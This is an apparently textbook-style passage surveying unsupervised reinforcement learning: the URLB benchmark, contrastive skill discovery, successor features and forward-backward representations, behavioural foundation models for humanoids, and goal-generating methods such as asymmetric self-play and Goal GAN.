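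## The URLB benchmark: does reward-free pretraining help on later tasks?

APT was tested on Atari games, DIAYN on running robots, and SMM on an arm that moves a block. The experiments also used different learning algorithms and amounts of practice, so their results don't show which intrinsic reward prepares an agent best. Laskin and colleagues built the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB) to compare such rewards under equal conditions.

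### The protocol

URLB has three simulated bodies and four later tasks for each:

| Body | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Walker, with two legs, which moves in a vertical plane | Stand, walk, run, flip |
| Quadruped, which moves in three dimensions | Stand, walk, run, jump |
| Jaco, a robot arm with a three-fingered gripper | Reach a target at the top left, top right, bottom left or bottom right |

Each test has three steps:

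1. Train the agent on an intrinsic reward for up to two million steps, and save copies of its networks after 100,000, 500,000, one million and two million.
2. For each task, start a new agent from the saved weights, with an empty memory of past experience.
3. Train it on the task reward for 100,000 steps and measure its score.

Of the eight methods, ICM, disagreement and RND are knowledge-based, APT and Proto-RL are data-based, and DIAYN, SMM and APS are competence-based. All eight use the actor-critic algorithm DDPG, or its relative DrQ-v2 when the input is camera images. Each result is the average of ten runs.

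Scores are percentages of what an agent achieves when it starts from random weights and trains on the task reward for two million steps, 20 times as many as the pretrained agents get. Like the DIAYN tests, the benchmark doesn't count reward-free practice. With that practice included, pretraining once and fine-tuning for all four tasks of one body takes 2.4 million steps, compared with 8 million for training four agents from scratch.

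### How much pretraining helped

The best methods reached 40 to 70 per cent, and none matched the fully trained agents on most tasks. Pretraining therefore didn't replace long training on the task. But a pretrained agent might still be improving quickly when fine-tuning stops, so the result doesn't show how well it would perform with more fine-tuning.

Laskin and colleagues also gave agents with random weights the same 100,000 steps on each task. When the input was body measurements, these agents were competitive with most pretrained ones. This overall result hides large differences between bodies, as these scores after two million pretraining steps show:

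| Task | Random weights | ICM | Disagreement | RND | APT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker: walk | 748 | 713 | 782 | 828 | 759 |
| Quadruped: walk | 229 | 143 | 721 | 826 | 434 |
| Jaco: reach top left | 116 | 119 | 117 | 111 | 112 |

Pretraining with RND more than tripled the quadruped's score but made no real difference to the arm's. The walker learned to walk fairly well without pretraining, so it had less to gain.

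Pretraining helped more when the agent worked from camera images. On the walker's walking task, an agent starting from random weights scored 141 and one pretrained with disagreement scored 424, although one pretrained with APT scored 35. Part of the benefit probably came from learning to interpret images, but the benchmark can't separate this from learning how to move, because it carries over all the pretrained networks together.

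### When more pretraining does harm

Averaging the methods in each family gives 18 settings, one for each combination of three families, three bodies and two kinds of input. In nine of them, longer pretraining did not improve the agent or made it worse.

Longer pretraining can raise or lower scores on later tasks. After 100,000 steps of pretraining with APS, the arm scored between 153 and 186 on its four tasks, better than random weights on every one. After two million steps, it scored between 65 and 96, worse than random weights on three. With RND, longer pretraining raised the quadruped's walking score from 229 after 100,000 steps to 826 after two million.

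This is strong evidence that network weights don't automatically become a better starting point with more intrinsic reward. It is weaker evidence about exploration, because URLB discards the pretraining experience before the task begins, and that experience may have become more useful by the end of pretraining.

### Why the skill methods trailed

The competence-based methods did worse overall than the other two families. On the arm's top-left target, DIAYN scored 11 after two million pretraining steps, a tenth of the score of an agent that started from random weights.

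Laskin and colleagues suspect that the skill codes were too small. DIAYN had 16 skills, and the easiest 16 behaviours for a discriminator to tell apart are different ways of lying on the ground. Many earlier experiments used OpenAI Gym's simulated robots, and for some of these an episode ends when the robot loses its balance. This gives the agent a hint about the later task, because only upright behaviour keeps the episode going. URLB's episodes have a fixed length, so they continue even if the agent stays on the ground.

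*CIC* (Laskin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested this explanation on a one-legged hopper. In the Gym version, DIAYN earned more task reward during pretraining than ICM did. But an agent that received a constant reward of 1 per step did better than both, because staying upright prolonged the episode. When episodes had a fixed length, DIAYN and the constant reward both earned almost nothing. The hopping skills in the original DIAYN experiments are therefore weaker evidence for its objective than they first appear.

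The short fine-tuning period may also disadvantage skill methods. The agent has 4,000 steps, about four episodes, to choose one skill, and then fine-tunes only that one. Unlike the meta-controllers in the DIAYN and METRA experiments, it never combines several skills. URLB shows that these methods produced poor starting points for a single policy, but doesn't test whether their skills were useful as a set.

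### CIC takes the lead

CIC (contrastive intrinsic control) was the first skill-based method to lead URLB. Its codes are lists of 64 numbers, and its objective is

I(T;Z) = H(T) − H(T|Z)

where T is a transition, meaning a state and the one that follows it, and Z is the skill code. Contrastive learning trains one network on transitions and another on codes, so that each transition matches the code that was active when it occurred. The intrinsic reward is an entropy estimate like APT's, calculated for transitions in the learned space.

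With body measurements as input, CIC scored 79 per cent higher than APS, the next best skill method, and 18 per cent higher than Proto-RL, the next best overall. These figures exclude the best quarter and the worst quarter of runs, so that a few extreme results don't skew them.

The team also tried adding other terms to the entropy reward. The average scores, where 1 is a fully trained agent, were:

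| Added to the entropy reward | Walker | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Uncertainty of the discriminator | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Similarity between transition and code | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| The discriminator's score | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Rewarding the agent for matching its code did not help, and on the quadruped it did considerable harm. The codes still mattered for learning the space in which CIC measures distance. Without that training, the quadruped's behaviour collapsed.

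Laskin (2022), in *Unsupervised skill discovery with contrastive intrinsic control*, concludes that there is nothing wrong with maximising mutual information as long as the approximation is good. The table fits this conclusion poorly, because the best version rewards the policy only for varied transitions. CIC's lead is at least as much evidence for rewarding entropy as for learning skills. The agent also made little use of its learned skills when given a task. It tried codes in which all 64 numbers were equal, at values such as 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and kept the best.

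Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) introduced DiMS in *Discovering Mixture Skills for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*. DiMS organises skill codes into clusters and combines a skill reward with a curiosity reward. They report that it consistently outperforms a wide range of methods on URLB, which supports clustered codes as a way to improve pretraining, but only on the same three bodies.

### Keeping the world model

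In *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023) changed what the agent carries over from pretraining to include a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions. Their agent builds on Dreamer, which learns such a model and trains its policy on experience simulated with it. An intrinsic reward guides exploration during pretraining, but the model learns how the environment responds to actions, which stays the same when the reward changes.

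The average scores from camera images were:

| Agent | Reward-free pretraining | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | No | 17.7% |
| Dreamer | No | 28.2% |
| DrQ-v2 with disagreement | Yes | 39.0% |
| Dreamer with disagreement (Plan2Explore) | Yes | 76.6% |
| The same, with selective reuse | Yes | 83.1% |
| The same, with selective reuse and a planner | Yes | 88.9% |
| The full method, with a different curiosity reward | Yes | 93.6% |

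Pretraining with disagreement added 21 percentage points for DrQ-v2 and 48 for Dreamer, so the type of agent clearly affected how much it could reuse from pretraining. Changing the curiosity reward at the end added less than 5 points.

Selective reuse means keeping only the networks likely to help. Rajeswar and colleagues always kept the world model and always discarded the critic, which had learned to predict intrinsic reward. Reusing the critic made results worse on the new task. They kept the actor, the network that chooses actions, for the walker and quadruped but discarded it for the arm. Almost every movement earns reward in the walking tasks, so an actor that already moves around is useful. The arm earns reward only near its target, which an actor that has learned to keep moving elsewhere can miss.

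The planner uses the world model to simulate many action sequences, some of which the actor proposes. It repeatedly improves the most promising sequences before the agent acts.

With a world model, longer pretraining generally improved the results for all three families of intrinsic reward. This suggests that URLB's agents deteriorated partly because of what they carried over from pretraining, not just because they explored badly. On the arm, however, pretraining with random actions or skill methods worked better than the curiosity and entropy rewards, so a sophisticated exploration reward isn't always necessary.

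Some results were also below the high average. The walker scored 596 at running and the quadruped 642, each about three quarters of the fully trained agent's score. The walker's flip score was well above the fully trained agent's.

Rajeswar and colleagues point out that the environment is almost identical in pretraining and fine-tuning, which favours a world model. They therefore fine-tuned some agents in versions of the environment with delays, random disturbances and changes to the robot's body and sensors. Agents pretrained in the normal environment still did better than agents trained from scratch for the same 100,000 steps. On the quadruped with easy or medium disturbances, they also beat a Dreamer agent trained on the task for a million steps. This is evidence of robustness, but the robot still had much the same body and was still learning to walk.

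### Reusing the data

In 2022, Denis Yarats and colleagues tested whether the pretraining data that URLB discards at fine-tuning is useful. In ExORL, they collected data with reward-free exploration methods, calculated the task reward for each stored step and trained a new policy on the data without further interaction with the environment. Ordinary learning algorithms matched or outperformed algorithms designed for stored data. The latter usually keep a policy close to the actions in its data, which matters less when the data covers many alternatives.

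This approach avoids starting from a policy or critic that has adapted to the wrong reward. But it needs a reward formula that works on stored states, and the new policy has no useful data to learn from if exploration never reached the states relevant to the task.

Stored experience can also be used to train a world model for planning. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025) tested several methods on maze layouts that weren't in the training data. Planning with a learned model worked after training on as few as five layouts, while the other methods failed. The test compared ways of using reward-free data, so it doesn't show that an intrinsic reward is the best way to collect it.

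### New layouts and building tasks

A harder test of reuse changes the environment as well as the reward. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) uses XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of gridworlds with four or six rooms and changing rules about how objects interact. The agent sees only a five-by-five area. In the harder versions, it may have to trigger up to two rules before the goal becomes achievable, and other rules lead to dead ends. The evaluation uses 100,000 combinations of goals, rules and objects that are absent from pretraining.

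Pappalardo's method, ULEE, trains a policy with memory to get better at a self-chosen goal over several episodes. The agent practises exploring and adapting, skills it will also need on a new task. ULEE outperformed both learning from scratch and pretraining with DIAYN, including on new goals, rules and layouts. Its policy was also a good starting point for longer fine-tuning.

This is better evidence of transfer than success on URLB, although DIAYN is a weak baseline there. ULEE also had substantial help from its designers. Its default goals are particular counts of each type of object, which encourages the agent to change objects through the rules. The part of the program that selects goals also has access to the whole grid during pretraining, although the policy doesn't.

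*BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025) introduced an even harder task, in which a simulated robot arranges cubes into target structures. One target is a T with two cubes resting on a third. It falls over unless the robot turns the bottom cube by about 45 degrees, so that its longer diagonal supports the others. A leaning tower needs temporary supports and counterweights. Placing them is a useful subgoal, even though the supports have to be moved again before the tower is finished.

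In the reward-free test, agents practise with one, two or three cubes without seeing the target structures, then have to build those structures without fine-tuning. The simulated robot is only a gripper, which makes control easier. MEGA, a method that trains the agent to reach states it has rarely visited, completed both one-cube tasks and improved on two-cube tasks. MEGA and a similar method made almost no progress with three cubes.

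The failure also occurred without pretraining. When Ghugare and colleagues trained agents directly on a detailed reward for each structure, the agents stopped succeeding as the number of cubes and the difficulty increased. The reward-free agents had not learned general building skills that worked without fine-tuning, and the benchmark doesn't show whether fine-tuning would have helped.

### A verdict on fine-tuning

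Fine-tuning works well for reusing reward-free learning when the agent's body and surroundings stay nearly the same, especially if the agent keeps its world model. It is unreliable when the agent keeps only its policy and critic, and more pretraining can then make the starting point worse. The gridworld results show some transfer to new rules and layouts, but there is no good evidence yet that fine-tuning lets agents reuse reward-free learning on complex building tasks.

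## Reusing skills through successor features, from VISR to humanoid control

Fine-tuning adjusts an agent's networks separately for each new task. An agent that already has several skills may only need to know which one suits the task, but trying them all requires more interaction with the environment. With successor features, the agent can use what it learned before it was given the task to calculate how well each skill would do.

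### Scoring a skill without running it

Suppose an agent picks fruit in an orchard, and each task sets a price for apples and a price for pears. The agent describes every step by two features, the number of apples and the number of pears it has just picked. Its reward is

r = φ·w

where φ is the list of features and w is the list of weights, here the prices. If w = (1, 2), picking one apple and one pear earns 1 + 2 = 3.

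A skill's successor features, written ψ(s,a), are the discounted sum of future features the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the skill. If the skill picks an apple on the first move and another on the third, and γ = 0.9, the entry for apples is 1 + 0.9² = 1.81. The reward at each step is a weighted sum of features, so the return is the same weighted sum of their totals:

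Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a)·w

When the reward weights change, the agent multiplies its stored successor features ψ by the new weights to get the skill's value on the new task. It can learn ψ with the same methods it would use for Q values, treating each feature as a separate reward. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) developed this approach in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, building on Peter Dayan's 1993 successor representation, which predicts how often an agent will visit each state.

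### Generalised policy improvement

The agent can also combine skills. Suppose it has two, with these successor features (apples, pears) at a fork in the path:

| First move | Then follow skill 1 | Then follow skill 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left | (4, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Right | (1, 0) | (0, 5) |

If both fruits are worth 1, going left is worth 4 with skill 1 and 2 with skill 2, while going right is worth 1 and 5, respectively. The agent goes right because 5 is the highest value. If pears are instead worth −1, the weights are (1, −1). Going left is then worth 4 with skill 1 and 0 with skill 2, while going right is worth 1 and −5, so the agent goes left.

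This rule is called generalised policy improvement:

π(s) = arg max over a of [ max over i of ψᵢ(s,a)·w ]

In every state, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any of its skills, so it may start with one skill and continue with another. With exact values, this combined policy is at least as good as every skill in the set, from every state. Suppose the agent takes the best first action and then follows the skill that gave that action its value. Its expected return is at least as high as if it had followed any single skill from the start. Choosing again after the first action can't lower that return, because the best option is worth at least as much as continuing with the same skill. The same argument applies after each later action. The combined policy can be strictly better than every skill when different skills are best in different states.

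Errors in the estimated values weaken this guarantee. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, the combined policy can fall short of the best skill by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 40ε when γ = 0.95. Barreto and colleagues also prove that the combined policy performs nearly as well as the best possible policy if the agent already has an optimal policy for a task with similar weights.

The first test of the method used four rooms containing 12 objects of three types. Each of the 250 tasks lasted 20,000 steps and gave the types new rewards. Agents with successor features earned more than twice the average return of a method that reused old policies differently, and that method earned about twice as much as Q-learning. In a second test, a simulated two-joint arm trained on four targets and also improved at reaching eight others.

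These experiments show that skills can transfer when the features suit the tasks, but not how an agent could find such features without a task. In the four rooms, the researchers either supplied the features or learned them from the rewards of the first 20 tasks. The arm's features were its distances to all 12 targets, including the eight used for testing.

### VISR: the skill code as a set of prices

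Hansen, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features*, learned the features from a mutual-information reward like DIAYN's. Their method, VISR, uses a discriminator of the form

log q(w|s) = φ(s)·w + constant

where w is the skill code and both φ(s) and w are lists of five numbers with length 1. The discriminator's output is therefore also a weighted sum of features. A skill code that DIAYN would treat as a label becomes a set of task weights, and every skill trains on the task its own code describes.

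During pretraining, the agent draws a random w, earns φ(s)·w at each step and learns the successor features of the resulting behaviour. The network φ trains to make its output point in the direction of the active code. When a real task arrives, the agent takes these steps:

1. Run skills with random codes for 50 episodes or 100,000 steps, whichever comes first, and record the features and rewards.
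2. Find the w for which φ(s)·w best matches the rewards, by linear regression.
3. Apply generalised policy improvement to the skill with that code and several skills with similar codes.

Hansen and colleagues pretrained agents on each of 57 Atari games for 250 million steps without the score. On a scale where random play is 0 and a human is 100, the results were:

| Agent | Steps with the score | Median | Mean | Games at human level |
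|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN with five skills | 100,000 | 1.55 | 16.65 | 6 |
| VISR with random, untrained features | 100,000 | 3.60 | 40.01 | 10 |
| VISR without generalised policy improvement | 100,000 | 6.81 | 102.31 | 11 |
| VISR | 100,000 | 8.99 | 109.16 | 12 |
| DQN without pretraining | 10 million | 8.61 | 27.55 | 7 |

VISR matched DQN's median score with a hundredth as much training on game rewards, although the figures in the table exclude its pretraining. Its high mean comes from very large scores on a few games. On half of the games, its score was less than 9 per cent of the way from random to human play.

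The regression helped. When the researchers replaced it by choosing the random code that had earned the most in the same recorded episodes, the mean score fell from 109.16 to 63.57. Regression can use data from every episode, including those in which the agent played badly.

### What APS adds

VISR explores poorly, like other discriminator methods, so *APS* adds APT's entropy reward to VISR's reward, φ(s)·w. In a gridworld where a key opened the passage to a target, VISR did better than APT. With two keys and two passages, APT did much better, presumably because VISR explored too little. The test reward gave the agent 1 for picking up a key and 10 for reaching the target, so the agent did not have to learn on its own that keys were useful.

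On 26 Atari games, APS had a median score of 49.2 using only the inferred weights and 58.8 after fine-tuning. The APS team's own version of VISR reached 31.9 with the same fine-tuning. Across all 57 games, APS beat the human score on 15, compared with 12 for VISR. APS's lead in mean score is uncertain. On the 26 games, *APS* reports a mean of 99 for APS and 64 for VISR, but Hansen and colleagues had reported 111 for VISR on the same games.

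### Forward-backward representations

With only five features, an agent can express few tasks exactly. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, start instead from the states an agent will visit. The successor measure M(s,a,s′) is the expected discounted number of future visits to s′ after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. If the reward depends on the state, the policy's value is

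Q(s,a) = Σ M(s,a,s′) r(s′)

This works for any such reward, but M is enormous. In a world with 10,000 states, it has 100 million entries for one policy and one action. Touati and Ollivier therefore approximate it with two networks:

M(s,a,s′) ≈ F(s,a,z)·B(s′) ρ(s′)

Here z is a code for the policy and ρ(s′) is the share of the training data in state s′. The forward network F summarises where the agent will go, and the backward network B summarises how it can get to a state. Each produces a list of d numbers. Substituting this into the formula for Q gives

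Q(s,a) ≈ F(s,a,z)·z_r, where z_r = average of r(s)B(s) over the data

To handle a new reward, the agent only has to compute the average z_r. In every state, the policy with code z takes the action with the largest F(s,a,z)·z. When z = z_r, that quantity is the policy's own value for the new reward, so no change of action can improve the policy, and it is optimal.

For example, the code for reaching a state g is B(g). To reach g while avoiding another state h, the agent uses B(g) − λB(h), where λ sets how strongly it avoids h. An agent can also use METRA's codes to reach a goal without further training, but they don't cover arbitrary rewards, such as this one with a penalty for h.

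Training needs no reward. The program takes a recorded step from s to s₁ and an unrelated state s′ from the data. It then adjusts F and B so that the predicted visits to s′ from s match the discounted prediction from s₁, plus one visit if the agent has just reached s′. The method explores with randomly chosen codes, but it can also learn from data collected in any other way. F and the policies depend on each other, so they have to improve together.

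In two mazes, a simulated arm and the game Ms. Pac-Man, the method matched agents trained specifically to reach goals. With a code length of d = 25 in one maze, the agent often stopped right next to its goal, because short codes don't distinguish neighbouring states well. For Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers restricted B to the player's position, which makes positions easier to represent but means the agent can't be given a reward for anything else, such as eating dots.

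### Does zero-shot reinforcement learning exist?

*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) tested these methods on 13 tasks from URLB. An agent first learned from recorded experience without rewards. It then received a reward function and had to act on it without planning or further training. This requirement is stricter than that of DADS, which plans with its learned model when a task arrives.

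Every method learned from the same sets of recordings, several of which were collected by different exploration methods. The comparison therefore measures what an agent learns from data, independent of how well it explores. For each task, the researchers also trained an ordinary agent on the same recordings with the rewards included.

Forward-backward representations were the most consistent method, and reached 85 per cent of the ordinary agents' score when given a good set of recordings. Successor features did well with Laplacian eigenfunctions, which tend to change slowly as the agent moves around, but gave inconsistent results with features from most other sources, including ICM's inverse model and APS.

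This is good evidence that an agent can prepare for many rewards at once when its body and surroundings stay the same. But the 85 per cent is relative to an ordinary agent, which may itself perform badly if trained on poor recordings, so a high percentage doesn't necessarily mean that the robot walks well.

Later work questions how much of the method is necessary. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) learns features by predicting a compressed form of the next state. Touati and colleagues had found features of this kind unreliable. The 2026 paper reports that they tend to collapse until different states look alike, but that a simple penalty that keeps the features distinct makes them competitive with methods that learn the successor measure.

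*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) simplifies the forward-backward method. Its networks predict future visits under the policy that collected the data, instead of under every policy the agent might need. This removes the circular dependence between F and the policies. However, the agent improves on the recorded behaviour by only one step, so the original proof of optimality no longer applies.

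### Behavioural foundation models

Researchers now call a network of this kind a behavioural foundation model. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a model that gives an agent near-optimal policies for any reward in a given environment, with little or no extra computation. Others use the term more loosely: *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) includes models that control agents in changing environments, and *Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2025) includes controllers that learn by copying other trained policies. The success of such a copying controller is weak evidence about learning without a task reward.

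*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni et al., 2025) presents Motivo, a controller for a simulated humanoid and the best-known example based on forward-backward representations. A user can give Motivo a movement to copy, a pose to reach or a reward function, and it converts each into a code z for the policy. Tirinzoni and colleagues describe its performance as competitive with methods trained for each task, which is a weaker claim than saying it matches them.

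Motivo learns its movements from both reward-free exploration and motion-capture recordings of people, which have no action or task labels. A discriminator compares the humanoid's states with the recorded ones and rewards the policies for producing similar states. The recordings show the agent which of the many possible ways of moving a body are worth learning. Without such recordings, VALOR found no natural walking on a humanoid, and METRA's humanoid moved around but had no incentive to move like a person.

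*BFM-Zero* (2025) applies forward-backward representations to a real robot, the Unitree G1 humanoid. One policy can track movements, reach poses and optimise rewards without retraining, and a short search over codes can adapt it further. As with the four-legged D'Kitty, success on hardware is stronger evidence of reuse than results in simulation alone. To prepare the policy for the real robot, the developers varied the simulated physics during training, gave it a record of recent observations and added hand-designed reward terms. Like Motivo, it also trained with recorded human movement, so its success does not show that a robot could discover those movements by itself.

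### Rewards the features can't express

A regression can find the right weights only if the reward is a weighted sum of the features. Suppose that red apples give a reward of 1, green apples give a reward of −1, and both are equally common. An agent whose features count apples but don't record their colour will give apples a weight of 0 and ignore them. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) states that if the features can express the reward exactly, regression recovers it and the resulting policy is optimal. This result assumes that the policies were trained perfectly.

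Forward-backward representations would avoid the problem if they represented M exactly, because their theorem would then cover every reward. But Touati and colleagues point out that an exact representation takes infinitely many numbers in a continuous world. With d numbers, the policies are exactly optimal only for a d-dimensional family of rewards. A reward unrelated to anything in B gives z_r = 0, so the agent treats it as no reward.

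Unless a designer supplies a formula for the reward, the agent also has to learn what the reward is by reaching some rewarding states. If the reward is sparse, 100,000 steps of random skills might yield no reward, and regression would then give every feature a weight of zero. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) addresses this kind of transfer, in which the agent learns about the new task by interacting with it.

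### Missing data and long sequences

Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that their method doesn't solve exploration. Like the policies in ExORL, it can learn only from what the recorded data contains. In the humanoid systems, human motion supplies part of what the agent would otherwise have to find by exploring.

Generalised policy improvement also struggles with tasks that need several skills in order. Suppose one skill fetches a key and then stops, and another walks to a locked door and opens it if the agent has the key. At the start, neither skill alone would open the door, so both have a value of 0 if the reward is for opening it. The agent has no reason to fetch the key, even though using the two skills in turn would solve the task. Fetching the key is an instrumental subgoal, but it gets no value because generalised policy improvement calculates the value of each action as if the agent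 would follow a single skill from then on.

A forward-backward agent can avoid this in principle, because it has a policy for the door reward and isn't limited to a fixed set of skills, but it still has to predict the whole sequence accurately. If its predictions of future visits are off by ε on average and rewards lie between −1 and 1, Touati and Ollivier's bound on the lost return is 3ε/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 that is 300ε, so small errors can matter a lot when the agent has to look far ahead.

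*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) argues for an extra adaptation step that searches the family of policies for one better than the first guess. This may recover some of the lost performance, but the search can only find behaviour that the family already contains.

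## Goals the agent sets itself: asymmetric self-play and goal generators

A forward-backward agent can head for any state it is given, but only if its training data covers the route. An agent can collect such data by setting itself goals and practising them. It needs a way to choose these goals because most states it could aim for are already easy to reach or far too hard.

### Why intermediate goals teach most

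Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 for failing, and makes several attempts at the same goal. A common kind of learning algorithm, the policy gradient, makes the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in worse-than-average attempts less likely. The rewards compare with the average like this:

| Success rate | A success, relative to the average | A failure, relative to the average | Average squared difference |
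|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never happens | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | +0.9 | −0.1 | 0.09 |
| 50% | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | Never happens | 0 |

If all attempts fail or all succeed, the rewards are equal and the algorithm can't use them to identify which actions helped. The last column is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and is largest when p is 50 per cent.

A success rate of 50 per cent doesn't guarantee that practice will help, though. An agent whose goal is to guess a coin flip also succeeds half the time, and it will never improve.

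### Alice and Bob

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, generated goals through a game between two policies that take turns controlling the same body. The policy called Alice acts for a while and then stops. In the reverse version of the game, the policy called Bob must return the environment to its original state. In the repeat version, the environment resets and Bob must reach the state in which Alice stopped. The rewards are

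Alice: R = c × max(0, t_B − t_A)

Bob: R = −c × t_B

where t_A and t_B are the numbers of steps that Alice and Bob take, and c keeps these rewards on a similar scale to the extrinsic reward. If Alice takes 10 steps, Bob takes 40 and c is 0.01, Alice earns 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 and Bob earns −0.4. If Bob fails, t_B counts as all the steps left in the episode. With a limit of 200 steps, some possible results are:

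| Alice's steps | Bob's steps | Alice's reward | Bob's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| 10 | 190 (fails) | 1.8 | −1.9 |
| 60 | 140 (fails) | 0.8 | −1.4 |

Alice gets no reward for a task that Bob can do just as quickly. A task that Bob can't do earns her a high reward, but the reward shrinks with every step she spends on it. Alice therefore does best by choosing the simplest task that Bob can't yet do. Once Bob learns it, Alice has to find another, which produces a curriculum of tasks that get harder as Bob improves.

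Alice also has to carry out each task. In a predictable environment, this guarantees that Bob can repeat the task, but he may not be able to reverse it because some actions can't be undone. So the method needs an environment that is nearly reversible or can be reset.

For small, predictable worlds, Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that the game can reach equilibrium only when Bob knows the fastest route from every state to every other. If Alice earned a reward on a task, Bob would be taking longer than necessary and could gain by switching to a faster route. If Bob were slow at a task that Alice never set, Alice could gain by setting it. The argument depends on each policy being able to switch to any better one, whereas real learning algorithms make small changes.

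### What Bob learned, and where the game stalled

In most experiments, the researchers mixed self-play with training on a task's extrinsic reward. In one maze, the agent had to turn on a light, open a door with a switch and walk to a flag. Alice at first touched nothing, then set tasks involving one object, and later two and three. Bob learned the maze task much faster with self-play than without. When Alice acted at random, it never used more than one object in an episode, and Bob learned more slowly.

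In the strategy game StarCraft, the agent had to mine minerals, build a barracks and train soldiers. Self-play greatly sped up learning and led to a higher final score than a novelty bonus based on visit counts. On two control tasks, a car in a valley and a swimming worm, it finally performed about as well as strong exploration bonuses, although the worm started earning reward sooner with self-play.

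These comparisons don't count the self-play episodes. Bob also trained on each task throughout, so they show that self-play can speed up learning but don't test whether he could reuse his skills on a task that arrived later. The benefit also depended on how the designers set the self-play episodes to begin. The maze task always started in the dark, so turning on the light was an instrumental subgoal. When self-play usually started with the light on, the reverse game worked well because Alice often turned the light off and Bob had to turn it back on. The repeat game did poorly because Bob got little practice at turning it on.

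The game can stall because Alice is rewarded for finding one hard task, not many different ones. With the swimming worm, Alice came to prefer one direction and mostly taught Bob to swim that way. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested a version in which Alice chose starting positions in a maze. Bob learned faster at first than with random sampling, but never learned to reach the goal from more than 40 per cent of the starting positions. Alice's policy tried actions spread around a single average, so it struggled to switch to starting positions in a distant part of the maze after Bob had mastered the nearby ones. *It Takes Four to Tango* (2022) adds that Alice's own ability to explore limits the goals it can set. Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggest using several Alices and encouraging them to behave differently.

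### A robot arm that learns to stack blocks

Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained Bob entirely through self-play in *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*. Alice controls a simulated robot arm and moves objects around a table for a fixed number of steps. Bob then starts from the same initial arrangement and tries to reproduce her final one. Alice earns 1 point for a valid goal and 5 more if Bob fails. Bob earns 1 point for each object in place and 5 for completing the arrangement. Alice's reward no longer depends on her speed, but a version with the original time-based reward performed about the same.

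Whenever Bob fails to reach a goal, it also trains to copy the actions Alice used to get there. Bob doesn't copy Alice on goals it has already reached, because Alice may have reached them by accident and by a poor route.

The team tested Bob on pushing, flipping, lifting and stacking, using one or two blocks. Bob learned all four tasks, although they were never set as training tasks. Policies trained directly on a mixture of these tasks failed completely. A hand-designed curriculum that gradually moved the goals further away taught a policy only to push and flip a single block. Even the most elaborate hand-designed curriculum didn't teach lifting or stacking.

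However, Bob solved none of the test tasks when the researchers stopped it from copying Alice. The policies trained on hand-designed curricula had no demonstrations to copy, so the comparison doesn't show how much of Bob's advantage came from goals of suitable difficulty. The results do show that a goal setter can help by providing demonstrations as well as goals.

In a larger experiment, Bob practised with up to ten objects of varied shapes and then faced new objects and arrangements, such as a table setting, a row of dominoes and a tangram puzzle. This version used 256 GPUs per policy instead of one. Plappert and colleagues describe Bob's performance on many of the new tasks as decent, but Bob had more trouble with rolling balls, curved pieces that fit together into a rainbow, and stacks of more than three blocks.

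This is stronger evidence of reuse than the 2017 experiments, because Bob needed no further training for the new tasks. But the robot and the table stayed the same, and every test goal was an arrangement of objects, which is also how the designers had defined Bob's goals in training. The designers also rejected goals in which nothing had moved or an object had fallen off the table. All the results are from simulation, because Bob has to start from the exact arrangement Alice started from.

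### Goal GAN

Alice needs practice of its own to learn how to reach new goals. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead train a network to propose goals without acting them out. Their method, Goal GAN, uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces examples and a discriminator learns to judge them. It repeats these steps:

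1. Train the policy on a set of goals and record how often it reaches each one.
2. Label a goal as suitable if the success rate is between 0.1 and 0.9.
3. Train the discriminator to recognise suitable goals, and the generator to produce goals that the discriminator accepts.
4. Make a new set of goals, two thirds from the generator and one third from earlier rounds, so that the policy doesn't forget what it has learned.

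Each goal's success rate comes from at most four attempts, so in practice a goal is suitable if the agent has both succeeded and failed at it. The first goals are places that the untrained policy happens to reach.

In a maze with several branches, a simple moving point's average success rate over all reachable goals rose from 1.4 per cent after the first round to 53 per cent after 10 rounds and 98 per cent after 100. The researchers also trained the four-legged ant to reach positions in an open space and in a U-shaped maze. It learned faster with Goal GAN than with asymmetric self-play or with goals chosen at random, many of which were impossible to reach. When the ant instead received a penalty for its distance from a random goal, it learned to stand still.

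Only about 20 per cent of the goals in the ant maze were suitable at any time, but the ant learned almost as fast as it did with a far more resource-intensive method that tested random goals and kept only the suitable ones. This suggests that a rough estimate of difficulty was good enough.

Goal GAN assumes that if an agent can reach a goal at all, it can learn to reach it reliably. Guessing a coin flip breaks this assumption, because the agent's success rate would stay in the suitable range however much it trained.

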